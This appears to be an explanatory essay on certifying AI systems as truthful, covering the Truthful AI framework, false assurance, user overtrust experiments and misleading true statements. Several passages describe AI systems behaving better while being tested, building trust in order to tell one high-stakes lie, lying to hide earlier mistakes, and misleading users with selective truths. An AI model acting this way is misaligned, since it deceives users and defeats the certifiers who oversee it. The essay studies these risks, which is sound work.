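# How certifying AI systems as truthful could backfire: false assurance, test-gaming and safeguards

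## What would a truthfulness certificate claim?

A truthfulness certificate would be a public declaration, from a body independent of the developer, that an AI system rarely states falsehoods. Most such systems are large language models, programs that learn from text to answer questions and converse in ordinary language. They sometimes state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones, and most users cannot quickly tell the difference. Other industries have long used certification to deal with this kind of problem. Buyers of food, financial services or security software cannot inspect what they buy, so an outside body inspects it for them. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, want the same for AI. They borrow the economist George Akerlof's argument that when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones with identical marketing, they discount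 every seller's claims equally, so a firm that spends more on quality cannot charge for it.

That proposal concerns trustworthiness in general. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) sets out an early and detailed scheme for truthfulness in particular. At the time, the language model GPT-3 would answer a question about smashing a mirror by warning of seven years' bad luck. The paper starts by observing that people who believe an AI system's falsehoods end up with wrong beliefs, while people who learn to distrust the system also reject its true statements, because they cannot tell which are which. If developers widely kept to a standard of truthfulness, people could rely on AI systems without verifying each statement, which Evans and colleagues consider a substantial benefit. But a certificate can also do damage by leading people to stop checking, since they will then catch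 fewer of the falsehoods that remain.

### Truthfulness, honesty and negligence

Evans and colleagues separate three properties that everyday speech runs together. For any statement S:

- A system is *truthful* if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is *honest* if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is *undeluded* if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system can still state falsehoods if its beliefs are false. These are ideals, and in practice the group calls a system truthful if it seldom states falsehoods. A system that never states anything trivially meets this definition, so developers also have to aim for informative answers.

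The group would hold AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty, mainly because outsiders can check it. To test honesty, a certifier must first establish what a system believes, and a developer could evade the test by building a system too opaque for anyone to tell. A system could also pass an honesty test while stating falsehoods, because training that rewards both honesty and some profitable falsehood can lead the system to believe the falsehood. Systems built from many AI components raise another problem, because they could produce falsehoods the way a company does when its spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false. The company has arguably lied, although she has not. A certifier of truthfulness avoids these problems by comparing the statement with the facts.

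The facts are not always available, however, and no system gets everything right. Evans and colleagues therefore settle on a narrower target, negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators judge how likely a statement is to be false and whether that likelihood is acceptable, given how confidently the system made it. Flatly asserting that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment could count against a system, but expressing the same view while noting that many people read the evidence differently would not.

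The second step is to decide whether an AI system could have avoided the error. One method is to compare the statement with what other systems say in the same situation. If a sales system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one band of it, and nearly every comparable system would have been more accurate or said it did not know, the claim is negligent. Another method is to have both the evaluators and a panel of benchmark AI systems score each statement for accuracy between 0 and 1, and call it negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. Neither method adjusts for the abilities of the particular system being evaluated, because that would reward firms for deploying systems that seem weak.

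A certificate on these terms would compare a system with its contemporaries. The standard would rise as AI improved, so a statement that was excusable one year could be negligent the next. The comparison can fail if every system in a trade has the same commercial reason to distort the truth, because they will all make similar false claims and none will stand out. To address this, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison, though doing so for many trades would be expensive.

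### Testing a system and judging a statement

The proposal has two kinds of institution. A certifier tests a whole system before release and declares whether it meets the standard. After release, an adjudicator hears challenges to particular statements and decides whether a statement was a negligent falsehood, or whether the system as a whole has fallen short. The certifier needs thorough access to the system and some guarantee that the developer will release the same one. The adjudicator needs a record of what the system said and in what context, and the power to punish violations.

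Adjudication has the advantage of using cases from real conversations. But it starts only when someone suspects a falsehood, and a person whom a system has misled may never complain. With certification, users rely on statements that nobody has yet examined, so it matters a great deal how well the test predicts their truthfulness. Evans and colleagues see advantages in using both, since each can miss falsehoods. They leave open whether certification should be voluntary, in which case it depends on customers preferring certified systems, or required for entry to a market such as an app store.

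### The average and the worst case

For whole systems, the group offers two measures. The first is the average rate of negligent falsehoods over a set of test inputs. Evaluators could count them per claim, per word, per question or per conversation, but a system can lower its per-claim rate by padding its answers. If it makes 5 false claims in 100, its rate is 5%. Adding 400 obvious truths lowers the rate to 1%, though the user hears just as many falsehoods. The group suggests combining several measures to reduce the incentive to pad.

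A plain count also treats every falsehood alike, and a plain average of accuracy scores can obscure a clear falsehood among half-truths. Evans and colleagues therefore propose scoring each claim as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a higher *a* puts more weight on severe falsehoods. With *a* = 1, four claims with an accuracy of 0.75 each together weigh as much as one claim with an accuracy of 0. With *a* = 2, they weigh a quarter as much.

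Detecting rare falsehoods requires long tests. For a system that errs on one input in a thousand, the group estimates that evaluators need at least thousands of inputs. The arithmetic supports this estimate, because such a system has about a 37% chance of answering 1,000 independent questions without an error, and the chance falls to 5% only at around 3,000 questions. A panel of experts could not judge that many answers by hand, so evaluators must automate part of the work.

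The second measure is the worst case. Evaluators search for the inputs that produce the most severe falsehoods, using human testers and tools that expose a model's inner workings. Requiring that no input produce a negligent falsehood is probably too strict, because systems of this type behave erratically on some inputs. The group suggests a weaker requirement, that a system never lie to conceal an earlier mistake. To test this, an automatic questioner would follow up each false answer with related questions and contrary evidence. The system would pass if it gave its best guess each time and revised its answer when the evidence warranted it.

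A certifier who reported only the average could miss the most dangerous kind of system. In a note on probability estimates, Evans and colleagues describe a person who is extremely accurate in order to win trust, but who tells one high-stakes lie. That lie would barely change the average. A worst-case search might find it, but finding nothing wouldn't prove that the system has no such fault, because the evaluators may have looked in the wrong place.

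### Weaknesses the proposal admits

Evans and colleagues caution that the average rate is informative only if the test inputs resemble real use. For a narrow job such as customer service, hired testers can perhaps behave as customers do, but this is much harder for a general conversational system because people bring it almost anything. Conversations with paid testers are also slow and expensive, which pushes the certifier towards automated testers. They warn that if automated testers behave differently from people, a system could be truthful throughout certification and lie to users afterwards. As a partial remedy, they suggest that evaluators also search a system's early real conversations for falsehoods, with the users' consent.

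A firm can also give the certifier one version of a system and release another, and a user who reaches the system over the internet cannot see what software is running. Proving from a distance what software is running is called remote attestation, and the group knew of no general solution that did not require trusting some part of the remote machine. A trusted third party could host the system, or certifiers could audit companies occasionally and withdraw certificates from those that cheat. Users could confirm that a given company deployed the system and describes it as certified, that a known certifier has certified one of the company's systems, and that no certifier has ever revoked one of its certificates. These checks concern only the company, so users must still trust it to run the certified software.

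Evans and colleagues also concede that certification could cause harm even if it raises trust as intended. People who distrust a source do not stake much on it, which protects them. If a standard raised trust but let through occasional falsehoods, people could base high-stakes decisions on false statements, causing rare but large harms. The group replies that total harm would plausibly still fall, since many small harms can outweigh a few large ones, and that people should take extra precautions when the stakes are high. This reply depends on how people behave when they see a certificate, and the group had no data on that. *Truthful AI* is a work of analysis, and its discussion of governance ends with a call for experiments to test, among other things, whether standards raise trust in AI and whether people end up better informed.

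### What exists today

No public scheme appears to certify truthfulness itself. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten AI governance instruments, including the EU's AI Act, a safety benchmark, professional certifications and a consumer label. They scored each on dimensions such as independent assurance, coverage of a system's whole life and usefulness as a market signal, but not on truthfulness. They chose the ten for variety, so a smaller scheme may well exist outside the sample. Three schemes come closest. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, includes testing for hallucinations (fluent but false output), according to the Cloud Security Alliance. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* is an independent test of a company's adapted model against set criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard under which, as CEPA explains, private bodies certify how a company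 manages its AI.

The closest thing to an official truthfulness rule is in a US memorandum to federal agencies, and it involves no certificate. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires that the language models agencies buy "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy across the government. Individual agencies have begun to apply the rule, as the Department of Energy (2026) did in guidance of May 2026. To judge compliance, agencies must ask the vendor for its acceptable-use policy, its own technical summary of the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. They may also ask for more, including benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased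 AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that this process has vendors evaluate themselves and that the memorandum does not mention independent evaluation. Her objection is reasonable, because an agency that follows the minimum procedure relies on what the vendor chose to write down.

A future certifier would also have to choose a definition. Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, a white paper from the University of Bonn, make truthfulness one of six principles for certifying AI. They cite *Truthful AI* but count an answer as a falsehood only if the model had access to the truth, in its training data or a knowledge base, and produced something else. If a developer trains a model solely on flat-earth literature and it says the Earth is flat, they would call that incompetence. The same answer would be negligent under Evans and colleagues'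 definition, because other systems answer correctly and the developer should have supplied the information. A user who saw "certified truthful" would have little way to tell which definition the certifier had used.

### What a pass is worth

False assurance is confidence that a certificate creates and that the certified system does not deserve. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much confidence a pass does deserve:

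P(truthful | pass) = P(pass | truthful) × P(truthful) / P(pass)

Suppose that 1,000 systems apply for a certificate and half of them are truthful, meaning that they meet the standard in ordinary use. If 95% of the truthful systems and 30% of the untruthful ones pass the test, then 475 truthful and 150 untruthful systems receive certificates. The probability that a certified system is truthful is therefore 475/625, or 0.76. In this illustrative example, the certificate is useful because it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.76. But even though nobody has cheated, a user who treats it as a guarantee is overconfident by 24 percentage points.

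If developers learn to game the test so that 80% of the untruthful systems pass, the number of untruthful systems with certificates rises from 150 to 400, and the probability that a certified system is truthful falls to 475/875, or 0.54. The certificate is then almost worthless, though it looks the same as before. If 95% of the untruthful systems passed, the same share as of the truthful ones, a pass would carry no information.

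The certifier's own statistics would be misleading. Passes have risen from 625 to 875, as they would if the industry had improved. An observer who believed that only 30% of untruthful systems could pass would conclude that about 88% of applicants were truthful, and that a certified system had a 0.96 probability of being truthful. The true probability is 0.54. Undetected gaming can therefore raise confidence in the certificate while removing the grounds for it.

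The result also depends on the share of applicants that are truthful. If only a fifth were, a certified system would have a 0.44 probability of being truthful, even with the ungamed test.

Untruthful systems can pass more often if developers tune them to the test, if they recognise the test and behave better while it lasts, or if the certifier has reasons to approve systems it should refuse. False assurance can also arise when the test is sound. A developer may change the system after it has passed, so that the certificate no longer describes the product in use. A system may mislead people with true statements, which the standard permits. Users may also think the certificate covers more than the certifier tested, and stop checking answers they would once have checked.

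## Do people trust a certified system too much?

A certificate is supposed to raise trust, so higher trust alone is not a problem. It helps people who were too suspicious of an accurate system, because they stop rejecting true answers. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its accuracy justifies, and its clearest sign is that people accept wrong answers they would otherwise have caught. To test whether certificates cause overtrust, researchers would have to give people a system that makes mistakes, present it as certified to only some of them, and count how many mistakes each group accepts. In most experiments on AI labels, researchers instead describe an imaginary product and ask people how much they would trust it, which measures attitudes but not reliance on wrong answers.

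### When less checking outweighs fewer errors

Suppose that an uncertified system gets 4% of its answers wrong and that its users catch half of these errors. The other half, 2.0% of all answers, go unnoticed. A certified system gets only 3% wrong, but its users feel reassured and catch just a quarter of the errors, so they accept errors in 2.25% of all answers. The certified system is better, yet its users are slightly worse informed. The numbers are invented, but the relation behind them is general:

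undetected errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

At an error rate of 3%, users break even if they catch one error in three, because the rate of undetected errors is then 3% × 2/3 = 2.0%, the same as before the certificate. If the certificate had lowered the share of errors they catch from 50% to 40% and no further, the undetected rate would have fallen to 3% × 60% = 1.8%, and users would have been better off.

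How much vigilance people can lose without ending up worse off depends on how carefully they checked before. The table assumes the same fall in the error rate, from 4% to 3%.

| Share of errors caught before certification | Undetected errors before | Share users must still catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 33% |
| 75% | 1.0% | 67% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 87% |

If certification cuts the error rate from 4% to 3%, people who used to catch a quarter of the errors could stop checking and be no worse off. People who used to catch 90% would be worse off if they began catching less than 87%. A reassuring label is therefore riskiest for careful users, such as an editor who checks AI output for a living. It can't hurt people who never checked, provided that certified systems do make fewer errors. If they don't, because developers have gamed the test, any drop in checking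 lets more errors through. For example, if the error rate stays at 4% and users catch 25% of errors instead of 50%, undetected errors rise from 2% to 3%.

Certification may also change how much people use a system. If users still catch half of the errors, the certified system leaves 15 undetected errors per 1,000 answers, compared with 20 for the uncertified one. But if people ask a third more questions because the system is certified, the number of undetected errors rises back to 20. Whether the extra errors count as harm depends on where people would have looked instead, since search engines and colleagues are sometimes wrong too.

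But users who trust a certified system more also reject fewer of its true answers, a benefit that a count of undetected errors leaves out. Suppose that users wrongly reject 10% of the uncertified system's true answers, and that certification halves this to 5%. Per 1,000 answers, users then accept 22.5 falsehoods instead of 20, but reject 48.5 truths instead of 96. On these figures, the certificate leaves people worse off only if accepting a falsehood does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a truth. That is unlikely for restaurant recommendations but quite possible for drug doses.

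### Labels and stated trust

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that labels can considerably raise the trust people say they have in an AI system. In the first, 128 people, most of them living in Germany, imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to choose whom to interview. Half of them saw a certification label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what it meant. On seven-point scales, the label raised belief that the system was competent by 0.95 points, belief that it was well-meaning and principled by 0.84, and intention to use such systems by 1.10.

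The second experiment, with 232 people, compared a simple label with one that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The simple label raised belief in the system's competence by 2.06 points and the detailed one by 2.63. But the detailed label didn't show how well MyJob had met each requirement. Extra detail on a certificate can evidently increase confidence without helping people judge a particular answer.

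The third experiment had 846 participants, recruited to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. The detailed label raised belief in competence from 4.27 to 5.06 and intention to use from 3.40 to 4.04. The increase of about 0.8 points in belief in competence is less than a third of what the same label produced in the second experiment. The smaller estimate is probably the better guide, because the sample was larger and more representative, and because everyone, including those who saw no label, had read that such labels exist.

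The effect was much the same for systems that screen job or university applicants as for systems that recommend music or television series. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people may assume the certifier has already allowed for the higher risk. If so, they could be badly mistaken about a truthfulness certificate, because a certifier that measured the average rate of falsehoods over everyday questions would not have allowed for the higher risk of medical or legal questions.

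The third experiment also showed that one system's label can lower trust in another. Participants rated a second system, which the researchers said had no certification label. Those who had just seen a certified system rated the second one's competence at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among those who had not, and their intention to use it at 3.03, compared with 3.32. A certificate could draw people away from accurate systems whose developers never applied for one, and the certifier's mistakes would then affect more users. The effect might be weaker in a real market, because developers rarely advertise that they lack a certificate.

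The experiments show that labels can make people more willing to use a system, which affects how many errors they meet in total. They did not test whether labels make people check answers less, because participants never used these systems and so had no wrong answers to accept or reject.

In a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, but people who trusted the institution that issued the seal trusted the system more. In *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people on job interviews conducted by AI, how fair applicants thought the procedure was and how attractive they found the employer also depended on how trustworthy they thought the label was.

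If a seal works mainly through its issuer's reputation, a respected certifier with a weak test could do more damage than an obscure one, because its seal would influence more people. Its reputation might also rest on work that has little to do with AI. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025, *Formal verification for roboadvisors*) used such an issuer in an experiment with 520 people in Germany. They chose TÜV, a testing organisation that Germans know mainly for inspecting cars.

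The participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let a bank's financial adviser invest as much of it as they liked. A quarter got an automated adviser called FinBot, with no information about its quality. A second group read that TÜV had certified FinBot, and a third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly. The rest got a human adviser. On a five-point scale, average trust in FinBot was 3.16 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, and the differences were not statistically significant.

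The wording may explain part of this. The text about the certificate said that certification did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly, a caveat that a commercial label would be unlikely to display so prominently. But the text about the proof promised correct functioning outright, and it did not raise trust either. Tausch and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that people may not have understood mathematical verification or may have judged the adviser by their trust in banks. They also cite earlier research on website seals, which suggests that a label raises trust only up to a certain level, so it does not help a product that people already trust.

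The title of their paper asks whether verification might be irrelevant to stated trust and yet decisive for investment. The results only hint at an effect on investment. The median investment was €65,000 with the verified FinBot and €50,000 with each of the other two versions. On average, people entrusted €56,020 to the verified version, €54,454 to the certified one and €51,673 to the one without assurance. If assurance made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large in more than half of such experiments (p = 0.54). The money was also imaginary, and a large investment doesn't show that someone left a mistake unchecked.

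One statistically clear effect was that people who read about the mathematical proof felt they better understood how FinBot worked and what its limits were. They rated their understanding at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 3.16 in the certified group and 2.95 among those who had read nothing. Tausch and colleagues welcome this as a clearer picture of the system, but they measured only how well people thought they understood it. Someone who wrongly believes they know a system's limits may see less reason to check it.

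### Trust after people have used the system

In 2026, Magdalena Wischnewski and others published the experiment that comes closest to testing whether certificates cause overtrust. The figures here are second-hand, from a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI that uses the study's own title, *Certified But Imperfect*. In the experiment, 644 people worked online with an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. The system each person used was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable.

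Before using the system, participants rated their trust at 3.53 if it was certified and 3.19 if it was not. Certification also lowered their vigilance, their readiness to watch for mistakes, by about 5%, from 3.87 to 3.67. Nobody knows how such a rating translates into errors caught. But if the share caught fell in the same proportion, from 50% to about 47%, the certificate in the break-even example would still be well worth having.

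Once people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance, which both depended mainly on how reliable the system had proved. When a certified system performed badly, people felt more let down than by an uncertified one, and their trust fell further as a result. Overtrust would then correct itself, but with some damage to the reputation of certificates. Tausch and colleagues looked for a similar backlash by telling half of their participants that the investment had lost 3% a year. The loss of trust differed slightly across the four advisers, but follow-up comparisons found no reliable difference between any two.

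OwnYourAI also reports that, among people who used the unreliable system, those who had seen the certificate followed the system's correct advice more often. This is good evidence that a certificate can reduce undertrust, the rejection of true answers. But the measure covers only cases in which the system was right. Someone who followed all of the system's advice would score perfectly while accepting every error. Researchers need to count separately how often people reject wrong advice, because people who follow more correct advice may accept either more or fewer errors.

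People can correct their trust through experience only if they find out when a system is wrong. Investors eventually see their returns, and in the study by Tausch and colleagues, returns affected trust far more than any assurance did. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain of 10% a year than after a loss, even though the researchers had told participants that market conditions were partly responsible. People often ask an AI system a factual question because they don't know the answer, and nobody tells them later whether the system was right.

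Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin blemishes, each with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the reliability of the prediction and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants rated how far they trusted each assessment and estimated its quality, with a bonus for accurate estimates, but they did not learn the correct diagnosis. Over the 15 cases, their trust did not come steadily closer to the system's actual performance. Practice alone apparently teaches people little about a system's accuracy when they cannot see which answers were wrong.

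Certification could slow this learning further. In the break-even example, users notice errors in 2% of the uncertified system's answers but in only 0.75% of the certified system's. The certified system therefore seems to make less than half as many errors, although its actual error rate is only a quarter lower. Because its users check less, they notice a smaller share of its errors, and their own experience appears to confirm the certificate.

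### Better labels and warnings

A certifier could try to prevent overtrust by replacing the pass mark with a grade. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German-speaking adults pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products carried a red, yellow or green light for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and others had no label. People's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they would pay all rose with the grade. They rated unlabelled products about as highly as those with a yellow light.

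Pfeuffer therefore argues for compulsory graded labels. When a product lacks a pass/fail label, buyers cannot tell whether it failed the test or was never tested, and they may give it the benefit of the doubt. De Almeida and colleagues found that a missing label counted against a system, but they had told participants that the label was missing. A grade would also show whether a system had met a truthfulness standard barely or comfortably, which a pass/fail label does not.

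But participants followed the lights even though Pfeuffer assigned the colours to products at random and didn't explain how a product's performance on seven criteria became a single colour. Grades communicate a certifier's judgement effectively, and presumably do so just as well when the judgement is wrong. They had more effect on people who rated their own understanding of AI highly, so knowing about AI was no protection. Like de Almeida and colleagues, Pfeuffer measured attitudes to imaginary products, so the experiment shows that people can read a graded label but not that they would check a yellow system's answers more carefully.

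Publishing the test score would be more informative than a colour. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this kind of disclosure by measuring what people did. Participants worked on three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews, over ten rounds. In each round they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. A system's quality depended on its accuracy and the quality of its data. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only the accuracy score, and one group saw both.

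Without any scores, people used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when poor systems were common. When people saw only the accuracy score, they avoided most of the poor systems, and their results improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems on offer. The benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the market. The score helped people choose better systems but didn't make them hand over more decisions to AI overall.

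Even with accurate and complete information, many people trusted good systems too little. People who saw both scores avoided the poor systems, but they handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. On average, they did about 20% worse than if they had handed over every decision.

These results favour a certificate that reports a measured error rate over one that reports only a pass. But they depend on the accuracy scores being genuine. If developers gamed the test, a published score would steer people towards the systems that gamed it best. Participants also chose a system before seeing its answer, so the experiment measured reliance on poor systems but not whether people catch individual errors.

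Certificates could also state the system's weaknesses. Ventura and colleagues tested this kind of statement by varying what people read before they assessed the skin blemishes. One of five groups read that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the system's prediction a great deal even though the skin was the same. Only this introduction reliably changed how closely trust matched performance, and it did so only in ratings of individual cases, not in people's overall trust in the system. The set of cases participants saw explained substantially more of the variation than the text they had read. A statement of weaknesses on a certificate would probably matter even less, because most users would see it once if at all.

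Emphasising a system's weaknesses can also make people trust it too little. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether examining an AI system for faults would help people rely on it appropriately. The exercise did not improve their judgement of when to rely on the system, and people who saw its weaknesses early underestimated its performance and relied on it less. In the break-even calculation, such users might accept fewer falsehoods but also reject more truths, which could undo the benefit of choosing an accurate system.

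*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested warnings. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic, that is, to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Three groups saw a banner above the conversation throughout. The first group's banner disclosed only that the chatbot was AI. The second group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third group's banner included that warning and a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. A fourth group saw no banner.

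Disclosing that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of it. Trust in its moral qualities fell by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and trust in its performance fell by 0.11, as did its perceived objectivity. But after the conversation, people who had read a warning were about as convinced as the others that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends. The differences in how right people felt were only 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

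The warnings may still have had a modest benefit that the study missed. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and the margin of error around the results for self-perceived rightness extends to about 0.20. Flattery about a quarrel also differs from a false statement about something a user can look up, such as a tax deadline. The researchers ask whether the familiar warning that a chatbot may make mistakes is equally ineffective, but they did not test it.

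Still, the gap between how much people say they trust a system and how much it influences them matters for certificates. If a certifier relied on a disclaimer to keep users alert, their stated trust might fall while they went on accepting wrong answers. But the gap also weakens the case against certificates, because a label might likewise raise stated trust without making people accept more errors. The increases in trust that de Almeida and colleagues measured are therefore not enough to show overtrust.

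Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. A warning may affect people's considered judgement of the chatbot but not their feeling of being understood, which did not change in the experiment. People may also believe the warning but assume it applies to others. Or the warning may make people feel they understand how the system works, a feeling that other researchers have found can increase reliance on AI advice. A truthfulness certificate with a careful list of exceptions could have the same effect.

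Changing the certificate's main claim, for instance from "truthful" to "credible", would be easier than any of this, but none of these experiments compared such words. On the evidence so far, a measured error rate is the most promising addition to a certificate, because people have been shown to use accuracy scores to avoid poor systems. But no experiment has established that a better label makes people catch more errors in a system they have already chosen.

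People say they want much more from certification than labels. Gaballah and colleagues (2026) compared the views of experts and lay people. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, both groups wanted certification of high-risk AI to be compulsory and specific to its context, with tests under real conditions, frequent verification and stronger government oversight. However, in the 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, people most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood these seals least.

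The experts in the study by Gaballah and colleagues also wanted certifiers of decision-support systems, such as those doctors use, to assess how well the person and the AI system perform together. A truthfulness certifier could do this by giving typical users answers that include known errors, showing the certificate to only some of the users, and counting the errors each group accepts. This would measure undetected errors directly, but it would cost more than testing the system alone, and the result would apply only to users who check about as carefully as those in the test.

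## Can a system pass and still mislead with true statements?

A system that never states a falsehood can still leave people with false beliefs. Suppose a customer asks an AI financial adviser about a fund, and it truthfully replies that the fund has earned strong returns but doesn't mention that it is very risky. The customer concludes that the fund is a safe investment. Researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the same worry in response to *Truthful AI*, pointing out that a system limited to true statements could still cherry-pick the facts that support one side.

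Evans and colleagues left this gap on purpose. What they call broad truthfulness requires a system to avoid misleading people with true statements, and to be clear, informative and open about the limits of its knowledge. They thought this too vague for a standard, because developers would not know what to aim for and evaluators would struggle to recognise violations. They instead chose narrow truthfulness, which requires only that a system avoid stating falsehoods. It does not depend on how listeners react, and it almost never requires a system to volunteer information. They call this a good first step and accept that later standards may require more.

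### How a narrow standard could do harm

The main objection is that this first step could leave people worse off than no standard at all. It rests on four premises:

- A certifier has no direct access to the truth. It can measure only whether statements seem true to its evaluators.
- A standard against explicit falsehoods still permits omission, implication, storytelling and appeals to emotion.
- Some systems have an incentive to mislead, for instance because their developers train them to make sales. If a standard rules out falsehoods, training will push these systems towards the methods it permits. This is *displaced harm*.
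- A certificate raises trust in everything a system says, so people also become less wary of those permitted methods. This is *indirect harm*.

Displaced harm alone would make a certificate useless. Combined with indirect harm, it could make matters worse, because people would be less wary of the methods that systems had begun to use more. Ruling out most ways of misleading people would also help little if the rest work well enough, just as a strong chess program that may not give checkmate with its queen will still beat almost everyone.

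However, if misleading truths work better than lies, a capable system would use them with or without a standard, so the standard would do no damage. The objection must therefore also assume that lies are quicker. Systems would then tell many crude lies if there were no standard, and people would catch some of them and learn to be careful. A standard would remove those lies and the warning they provide. This is possible, but the reasoning does not show that it is likely. People might equally learn caution from a certified system that states no falsehoods but visibly slants its answers.

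### Credibility is not truth

A pass shows that a system is credible, meaning that it rarely says anything its evaluators consider badly wrong, but not that it is truthful. If nearly everyone, including the evaluators, holds a comforting but false belief, a system that repeats it will pass and one that denies it may fail. Developers then have a reason to train for the popular answer. If the system must also be consistent, it will need further falsehoods to support the first.

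Even when the evaluators are right, their scores may not match the harm done. With *a* = 2 in Evans and colleagues' severity formula, a completely false claim counts four times as much as a half-truth with an accuracy of 0.5. But blatant falsehoods are easier to spot, so suppose the two do equal harm on average. A system that makes 10 of each in 10,000 answers has a total penalty of 10 × 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 12.5. If its developer can halve one kind of error only by doubling the other, the lowest penalty is 10, with 5 blatant falsehoods and 20 half-truths. But the number of harmful errors then rises from 20 to 25.

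This is the case for certifying "credible AI" instead of "truthful AI". The name describes what the certifier measured, and it helps the standard's designers remember that their measure is only a stand-in for the truth. It might also attract less misplaced trust, but that is far from certain. In everyday English, "credible" means worth believing, so the word could reassure users just as much.

### Why judging single sentences is not enough

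Suppose an AI system says that Steve would turn up to a baseball game in slippers. Checking whether this is true would not show whether it misleads, because the remark also affects what the listener believes about Steve's character. The listener may now think he is more relaxed, less ambitious or less reliable, and some of these beliefs will be more accurate than before and others less. If the certifier called a remark misleading whenever it made any belief less accurate, hardly any description of a person would pass. If it required only that most beliefs become more accurate, a system could pass while giving a false impression on the one point that mattered, such as Steve's reliability when an employer is deciding whether to hire him.

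In some contexts, the literal content of a statement hardly matters. Suppose a user expects a system to report that all is well unless someone has launched nuclear missiles, in which case it will say that kittens are cute. If it says that kittens are cute when no missiles have been launched, the statement is true, but it leads the user to believe that a nuclear attack has begun.

Silence and expressions of doubt can mislead too. When a system that clearly knows a subject says it has no idea whether a claim is true, people may take this as evidence against the claim. This is a problem for the narrow standard, which treats caution and silence as safe alternatives to a risky statement. Several systems could also mislead a user together, if each makes one acceptable statement and the user combines them into a false conclusion that no single system stated.

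### Asking follow-up questions

Evans and colleagues have a partial answer called *truthfulness amplification*. The user questions the system about its earlier statements, and the standard against falsehoods applies to the replies. The customer in the first example could ask whether a day of independent research on the fund would change their mind. If the adviser says yes, the customer knows something is missing, and if it says no, it has stated a negligent falsehood.

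Whether a conversation was misleading can be a matter of opinion, so Evans and colleagues imagine a firm of "AI Auditors" that publishes its verdicts on such cases. A user could then ask the system whether the auditors would find the last three minutes of conversation misleading. The firm's past verdicts would make one answer clearly true and the other negligently false. The system might refuse to answer, but they hope that a refusal would look suspicious.

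The method depends on people suspecting something and knowing what to ask. In the slippers example, the listener would have to realise that Steve's reliability was at stake and ask about it. A user could instead ask a general question, such as whether the system has misled them in any way they would mind. But to answer that, the system must know the user well, and a system with that knowledge could also predict when the user won't ask and mislead them only then. Some questions also concern the system itself, such as whether it has told the user everything it knows. Evans and colleagues concede that evaluators would have only indirect evidence about the answers to these questions, and that this evidence would often be insufficient.

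Follow-up questions are probably more useful to certifiers than to ordinary users. Trained testers would know what kinds of omission to look for and could ask the questions before release on everyone's behalf. After release, even a few persistent users could deter developers if the penalty for a false reply were high enough. The group says researchers still need to work out which questions are necessary and how systems could learn to answer them.

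### Do systems switch from lies to misleading truths?

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing displaced harm. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The second experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o with its ordinary safeguards. The third used the same model with instructions to use only accurate and truthful claims in its arguments. Another AI system checked the claims against information on the internet.

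| When the model was told to argue for the theory | No rule | Accurate claims only |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Conversations in which it did argue for the theory | 97% | 85% |
| Average rise in belief, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 11.9 | 4.55 |

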